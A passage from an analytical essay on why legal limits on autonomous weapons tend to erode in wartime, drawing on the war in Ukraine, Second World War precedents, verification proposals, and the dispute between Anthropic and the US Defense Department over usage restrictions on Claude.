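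A drone programmed to dive on whatever lies below it in a city already breaks the rule of distinction, whatever states decide about autonomy. An army that wanted to hit only military targets would lose little under a rule requiring the drone to abort instead, because a random strike seldom does any military good, but an army that wanted to frighten the population would lose more. Oleksii Melnyk of the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, believes that Russia has shifted its attacks towards civilians and the rear since late summer, after failing to advance at the front. If he is right, such a rule faces the same obstacle as limits on bombing did in 1942, when Britain made civilian morale its target.

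### People and time

Human approval also requires people, and Ukraine has fewer than Russia. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how the outnumbered Ukrainians increasingly hold the front line with machines. If one pilot can attend to only one drone at a time, the number of trained pilots limits the size of an attack. That limit matters less to an army with twice as many soldiers, so requiring human approval hurts the weaker side more, as the submarine rules did.

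Requiring human approval may also become a disadvantage as combat speeds up. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre describes a possible tipping point at which combat is "just too fast for humans to respond". This frightens him because people would no longer control the violence. Two swarms fighting each other might reach that point, but a drone looking for a truck is far from it, since a pilot with a working link can approve the target in a few seconds. Speed is therefore a good reason not to require approval for each shot in missile defence, but a poor reason to drop the requirement altogether.

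In a September 2026 article, *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. The evidence supports her view of where the incentives lead, but how far they go depends on how often armies need to hit targets that nobody saw before the drone lost contact with its operator.

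### When a person approves what software proposes

A rule that a person must choose every target becomes less clear when software finds the targets and the person only accepts or rejects them. Armies call such software decision support, and most definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude it because a human gives the order.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently.

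An officer can obey a rule that a person must approve every strike whether they spend five minutes or 20 seconds on each target. The shorter time lets one officer approve 180 targets an hour instead of 12, and so do the work of fifteen. A government under pressure could gradually cut the time from minutes to seconds without ever clearly breaking the rule, much as the standard of "reasonable care" weakened in bombing.

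More time might not help if people tend to trust the software. The E-International Relations essay cites research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system despite evidence that it is failing. In that research, experts showed the bias as well as beginners, and training did not prevent it. Hoskins thinks human control of this kind is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the speed and authority of the AI.

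In the essay's own military example, a commander ignored a software warning rather than deferring to the machine. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, software known as Bugsplat estimated that 22 of 30 planned raids would each kill more than 30 civilians. General Tommy Franks answered, "Go ahead, we're doing all 30." The essay argues that running the software let commanders feel they had taken due care. A treaty that requires a human decision does not by itself ensure that the decision is careful.

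Ukrainian pilots face a milder version of the problem. A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda in October 2026 said that a pilot may not see a target while the AI detects it from a kilometre away and puts a square around it. The pilot still decides, but mostly about objects the software has picked out.

Weapons can also move between categories during a mission. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack. It may ask for human authorisation in some situations and act on its own in others. They criticise definitions that apply only to "full autonomy" or to systems that learn beyond human expectations, because these leave out most of the weapons in use. Critics say the American definition, by contrast,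 is so broad that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A state could obey a rule based on the narrow definitions while giving up very little, but a rule based on the broad one would take away weapons that armies have relied on for decades.

The premise about clarity therefore holds for rules that depend on the quality of human judgement. It is weaker for a rule that no weapon may select a target after losing its communications link, because an engineer could tell whether a given program obeys it. An enemy would still have to find out which program the weapon was running.

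### What an enemy can see

Two drones can have the same body, camera, processor and warhead even if only one can choose a target. Scharre and Lamberth point out that an observer may see a weapon's sensors but not the algorithm behind them. An inspector allowed to read the software would learn what it did that day, but the army could install a different version after the inspector left, far more quickly than it could build new missiles.

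The enemy can learn a little more from combat. If drones keep hitting their targets under heavy jamming, it can infer that something on board is steering them, but not whether a person chose the target first. Wreckage may contain a processor powerful enough to recognise vehicles, but that processor may only have been following a truck that a pilot had marked.

Ukraine has already had to try to work out whether Russian drones were being steered remotely or finding targets on their own. In October 2026 Beskrestnov suggested that one to three concealed devices in Kyiv might explain why Russian drones kept hitting so precisely. *No alien quantum modems* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that such transmitters could let Russia steer jet drones onto the city's bridges in real time. They would form part of a mesh network, in which each device passes the signal on to the next. *'Very difficult to defeat'*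 (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russia's use of these networks in long-range drones that carry cameras. Two months later Beskrestnov described drones whose own software searched for targets. Both accounts may be right about different drones, but a treaty limiting autonomous weapons would permit the steered drones and prohibit those that searched for targets themselves.

On 3 December a Russian jet drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. The damage would look the same whether a person had steered the drone there, software had selected the building, or jamming had thrown the drone off course.

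Suspicion alone can end reciprocity. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10 points compared with a war in which both sides use autonomous weapons freely, and loses 30 points if it obeys while the enemy cheats. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to cheating. Obeying is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below one quarter. A government that thought there was a 30 per cent chance of cheating would abandon the limit, even if the enemy was keeping it. The more a government feared defeat, the larger it would judge the possible loss to be, so a smaller chance of cheating would be enough to make it abandon the limit.

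The Second World War supports this premise less than the premise about cost, because the damage was visible and often only the intention behind it was in doubt. The German commanders who dismissed reports of Soviet gas attacks also had little wish to use gas themselves. Drone forces want autonomy much more than those commanders wanted gas, so they may be more willing to believe reports that the enemy has broken the limits.

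### Reasons to doubt the forecast

The precedents are few and come mostly from the same governments in the same war, and the limit on gas largely held. Scharre and Lamberth think the limits on submarines and bombers might have held better if the contest between those weapons and the defences against them had gone differently. Nobody knows how that contest will go for autonomous drones. Kryzhanivska reports that a Ukrainian laser has already shot down a jet-powered Russian drone.

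Autonomous weapons can also be unreliable, or dangerous to the army that uses them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that AI systems can fail abruptly in conditions they weren't trained for. A model trained in forests, for example, may misidentify vehicles in a desert. They also list friendly fire among the risks. In Ukraine both armies use the same Soviet-designed tanks, so a drone told to attack any T-72 could destroy one from its own side. Bell warns that an unrestrained race would produce brittle systems that an enemy can easily fool. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua has examined whether dummy targets can deceive AI guidance.

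These dangers give commanders a selfish reason for restraint, just as the risk of gas blowing back on their own troops once did. That reason is strongest near the front, where their own troops are, and weakest over an enemy city, where a mistake kills only the other side's people. The software will also probably improve, which would weaken the reason further.

Commanders also like to know what their weapons are doing. In 2021 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed seven principles for the American forces to preserve human judgement and reduce the chance of losing control of a weapon or attacking something by mistake (CNAS, 2021). An officer who has to answer for a strike, or who has only a few drones left, has good reason to want these things too. But this control does not require approving each target. An officer could be content to choose the area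 and the hour, as the US Navy was when it sent submarines to patrol Japanese shipping lanes and left the rest to their captains.

The most promising objection is that technology may make some rules easier to obey. Jamming makes onboard targeting necessary only if it cuts the link between drone and pilot, and armies have other ways to deal with jamming. The mesh networks that Russia uses over Kyiv can keep a person in control of a distant drone. Both Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that unreel a thin glass fibre, which carries the picture and the pilot's commands without interference from radio jammers. According to *Researchers* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi, Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers credit satellite-related upgrades. Better cameras would let a pilot recognise and mark a truck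 from further away, before the jamming begins.

An enemy can find and destroy relays, and a fibre adds weight and can snag or break. These methods work best against fixed targets such as bridges and depots, because a person can choose those before launch. They help much less against a truck that nobody has seen yet, on a road beyond the reach of the relay or the fibre.

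## What would make limits on autonomous weapons last longer

Better relays and cameras could make it easier to obey a rule that people must choose targets. Governments could also choose a rule that requires armies to give up less, find better ways to check compliance, or decide in advance what happens when someone breaks the rule.

### Three candidate rules

One proposed rule would require a person to approve each target before a weapon attacks it. A narrower rule would ban only autonomous weapons aimed at people, so a drone could pick out trucks or radars by itself but not soldiers on foot. The Red Cross includes such a ban in its proposal. A third rule would require a person to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

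The table compares these rules on the six properties drawn from the older cases. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Property | Human approval of each target | No autonomous attacks on people | Human decision on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military cost | High under heavy jamming (disputed) | Moderate (disputed) | Low for most states (disputed) |
| Clarity | Clear that a person must approve, unclear how carefully | Fairly clear, except for people in or near vehicles (disputed) | Clear for the order, unclear for the warnings and advice behind it |
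| Visibility of breaches | Poor | Slightly better, if films show drones hunting people under jamming | Very poor |
| Exposure to retaliation | High, so one suspected breach could end the limit | High, with the same danger | Of little use, since an enemy would answer the attack, whoever ordered it |
| Military preference | Drone units against, commanders divided | Divided | In favour |
| Exit | An army could install new software within days | The same | No treaty to leave |

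How much an army loses by requiring human approval is disputed because it depends on jamming. In the earlier example of 100 drones, the army made 14 fewer hits under the rule when the jamming came late and 42 fewer when it came early. If half of those drones had been targeting soldiers on foot and half trucks, a ban that covered only people would have meant 7 or 21 fewer hits. The share targeting soldiers may not be half, however. In Ukraine both armies use small drones to chase single soldiers, and an army that fights this way would lose far more hits under such a ban than one that mostly strikes vehicles and depots.

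The ban on attacking people also has an unclear boundary. A drone could still destroy a truck with its driver inside, and it is hard to say whether a soldier on a motorcycle counts as a person or a vehicle. The lawyer Natalie Nunn, in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), would forbid weapons that attack people "without meaningful human control". That qualification might win more support, but it would revive the argument over what counts as meaningful. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, treats AI that selects and attacks people as already unlawful, a view the United States and Russia do not accept.

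Most governments would give up little by keeping nuclear decisions in human hands, because few leaders want a computer to start a nuclear war. But fear for survival works against this rule too, because a government may want an automated system if it thinks a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. It could send launch orders to the surviving missiles, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve them. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that shrinking warning times meant the United States needed an automated system of its own.

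Outsiders cannot see whether a human or a machine decides on a nuclear launch, but this matters less than it does for drones. A state that keeps a human in charge of launches loses little if its enemy secretly lets a machine decide, so it has little reason to do the same even if it suspects this.

The nuclear rule therefore has the best chance of lasting. It would also change the least, since governments mostly want to do what it requires anyway. It would not affect the drones in Ukraine. Of the other two, the ban on attacking people would probably last longer, because armies could obey it and still use autonomous weapons against vehicles, radars and other drones.

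### The Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published the same commitment, which the two countries had never made together before. Russia, which has the largest stock of nuclear warheads, took no part.

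The statement is not binding, and it leaves open how much of the decision a machine may prepare. Suppose software predicts that 200 missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a response to the president. If the president approves it after a minute's thought, a human has made the decision, but without time to check whether the missiles exist.

Other nuclear agreements have since fared badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes this in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), but still thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements in other areas of AI or nuclear policy. Chang's *Taming the Terminator* (2025) also recommends starting with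 narrow, high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and leaving other matters to technical standards and national laws.

American and Chinese leaders have continued to discuss the subject under President Trump. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The new term could cause trouble later, because few people would apply it to the software a drone uses to recognise trucks.

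After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers more than the 2024 statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering major strikes and points out that neither government has explained how it would work. Until they do, officers on either side would have trouble saying what would breach it.

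### The blinding laser ban as a model

Supporters of an early ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That year China was offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and the US Army was preparing to field a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people. The Pentagon cancelled the American weapon in October, as states were finishing the protocol in Vienna. The protocol bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind, but not making or storing them. It also does not cover accidental blinding by rangefinders and other lawful lasers.

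Project Ploughshares calls the ban a major exception, because states have usually banned weapons only after seeing their effects in war. Nunn thinks states can repeat the success by identifying the one feature that ought never to become normal, banning it early and regulating the rest. She warns that autonomous targeting would be harder to undo later than a minefield is to clear, because the practice would have spread through software, training and procurement.

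Crootof thinks blinding lasers were much easier to ban than autonomous weapons would be. Permanent blinding was a distinctive injury that many people found repellent, whereas an autonomous weapon can carry an ordinary warhead and cause ordinary wounds. Armies also had many other ways to disable a soldier, but autonomous weapons may do things no substitute can, such as find a target without a radio link or react faster than a person. Navies already rely on some to shoot down missiles.

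Crootof has the better argument about how a ban would fare in a major war. Nunn gives better advice on timing and drafting, although the fighting in Ukraine has already used up much of the time in which she wants states to act.

Wording alone probably explains little of the laser ban's success. Scharre and Lamberth advise states to define a new weapon by its intended effect, since technical details soon change. In 1899, for example, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany released its chlorine from cylinders in 1915. The laser protocol's phrase "specifically designed" fits this advice. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons uses a similar phrase, "primarily designed", but governments have argued for decades about which munitions it covers. Armies have had a reason to read that phrase narrowly because they value white phosphorus for smoke screens, but they had no similar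 reason with blinding lasers.

### Logged decisions

Where restraint depends on reciprocity, each side needs some evidence that the other is keeping the limit. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, that armies keep tamper-proof records of human decisions to attack. Nunn also wants states to require audit logs. A simple version would work like this:

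1. An operator marks a target, and the control unit stores the image, time, location and command.
2. The unit computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the record.
3. The army sends the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret.
4. If another state disputes the attack, the army shows the body the record, and the body checks that it still produces the same hash.

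During a war this could show that the army had created a record at the time and had not changed it since, but not that the operator had looked carefully or that the record was true when made. An army could also fly some drones without logging them. If the enemy recovered one of these and the body held no hash for its serial number, the missing hash would be evidence of a breach, provided the serial number was genuine. But a government fighting for survival might refuse to open its records, because they would reveal how well its cameras worked and where its crews were.

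### Inspecting the software

Inspectors could also test the weapons. Each state would declare which software version its drones used and deposit a hash of that software. Inspectors would then jam a drone on a test range, put an unmarked truck in front of it and see whether the drone attacked. Later they could visit depots at short notice and check that the installed software matched the hash.

In peacetime these tests could reveal a good deal, though an inspector can try only a limited number of situations. They would also expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit, a problem Scharre and Lamberth see in arms control generally. In wartime, an army that updates its software every few weeks would soon be using versions nobody had tested, and it would probably not let inspectors into its depots.

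Wreckage would still be available. The OPCW's visits to Ukraine show that outside experts can examine evidence during a war if the state that collected it invites them. Experts could read the memory of a crashed drone and might learn what it would have done after losing contact with its operator. A designer could prevent this by encrypting the memory or making it erase itself. A treaty could require readable memory, but complying would help an army's enemy study its drones.

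### Controlling the chips

Some of the most detailed recent work on verification concerns large AI systems, not weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp, Oliver Marks and colleagues (2025), considers how states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It proposes security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and ways of learning from staff, such as whistleblower programmes. States would declare what their data centres were doing, and inspectors would compare these declarations with the evidence from each source. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the tools.

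Such a system might reveal that a country was training a very large model during a war, if the monitoring equipment still worked, but it would not show what a drone was doing, because software that recognises trucks can run on one small processor. These processors are also hard to keep from an enemy. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computing module in the V2U, a Russian drone that can search for targets by itself, despite American export controls.

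None of these methods would let one army confirm, week by week, that the other was following a rule on human approval. Logs and wreckage could help settle a dispute over a particular attack, which might be enough to keep the armies from abandoning the limit after an accident.

### Locks and suppliers

If governments cannot watch each other closely, the limit could be built into the weapon. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code. These locks work because the people who guard the weapons do not have the codes. The locks would not stop a president who wanted to use the weapons. Similarly, a lock against autonomous targeting would not stop a government that controlled the software and wanted to remove the lock.

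A lock built into a weapon can restrict an army that depends on a foreign supplier. In December 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States had modified the rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Ukraine was fighting for its existence, but the restriction lasted until the United States decided to supply such missiles. Ukraine builds most of its own drones, however, so a foreign government could not easily lock them in the same way.

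Companies can also restrict how customers use their AI models. The American company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies from 2024. In July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department. Its terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations but forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

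### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. He said that if the company refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department formally applied the label the following week.

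The department argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that no company should have a veto over their operations. It said it could not trust Anthropic because the company might disable or alter Claude during a war. Emil Michael, an under secretary, said the company had wanted officers to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its restrictions.

Anthropic replied that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company also argued that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had it. The department did not dispute this in the California case.

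Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the department could choose another supplier, but the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after its refusal, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

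On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in Clearinghouse, a database of court cases. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

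Anthropic gave AI's unpredictability as a reason not to let Claude choose whom to kill. The same unpredictability also helped the department. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and that she and Katsas suggested this could justify the department's distrust. But the department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so removing one company would not remove that risk.

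The dispute gives little reason to think a supplier can limit an army. Although the United States did not face conquest, the appeals court cited "an active military conflict" as a reason not to interfere when it refused in April to suspend the designation. The department also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In January Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so a new supplier would have trouble imposing the same limits. In a war for survival, a government could also use its legal powers to force a company to cooperate.

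A refusal can still cause delay. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests it could not replace them immediately. The delay would matter less for drones, because an army can train a small recognition model without help from a leading AI company.

### Terms of exit

States could write a treaty on autonomous weapons that requires a year's notice before withdrawal and forbids leaving during a war. The notice would give neighbours time to prepare and to try to persuade the government to stay. It would matter more than it did for landmines, because an army could install targeting software on its drones on the day its withdrawal took effect, whereas Finland will wait about two years for its new mines.

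The strongest objection is that such terms could drive out the states that most need persuading, as the landmine withdrawals suggest, or keep them from joining. A two-level treaty could reduce this problem. A state that withdrew from the stricter rule, which requires human approval, could remain bound by the ban on attacking people, as the older mine protocol still binds Lithuania. But this might make leaving the stricter rule seem more acceptable.

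### What a state may do after a breach

The 1925 ban on gas in effect let a victim reply in kind, but the landmine ban does not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could allow limited retaliation. A state that suspected a breach would have to complain publicly and let outside experts examine the wreckage. If they confirmed the breach, the state could suspend the human-approval rule towards that enemy alone, until the enemy stopped. The state would still have to obey the ban on attacking people.

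A quick and lawful response to cheating could make a limit less fragile. In the earlier example, a government gained 10 points from mutual restraint and lost 30 if it was cheated, so it would give up the limit once it put the chance of cheating above one quarter. If the response cut that loss to 10 points, obeying would be worth 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, where *p* is the chance of cheating, and the government would keep the limit as long as it put that chance below one half.

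The strongest objection is that a government that wants to use the weapon will always find a breach. A drone that hits an unexpected target would be even easier to misread than the sinking of the *Athenia*. Requiring outside experts to confirm the breach would help, but an inquiry can take months, and an army that is losing ground may not wait. A faster procedure would keep more states within the rules but would rely on weaker evidence, so more of the responses would be to accidents.

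### Training

Armies could also prepare to fight under the limit by training under heavy jamming, buying relays and fibre-controlled drones, and programming their drones to abort when they lose contact with their operators. Officers would then know how to win with a person choosing the targets, and would have less reason to think they needed autonomous weapons. This follows from Legro's argument that armed forces turn first to the methods they have practised.

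Soldiers sometimes enforce a limit themselves. Scharre and Lamberth describe how Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing men they caught with it. Drone crews work far from the people they attack and run less risk of capture, so they have less reason to fear such treatment. Their restraint would depend more on training and on what their commanders reward.

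The strongest objection to relying on training is that a single order in December 1941 overturned the doctrine American submarine crews had trained under. Heavy losses could undo training more gradually, as an army replaces trained crews with recruits who have only fought under jamming. Training would therefore help most in the first weeks of a war, when an accident or a false report could end the limit before either side was desperate.
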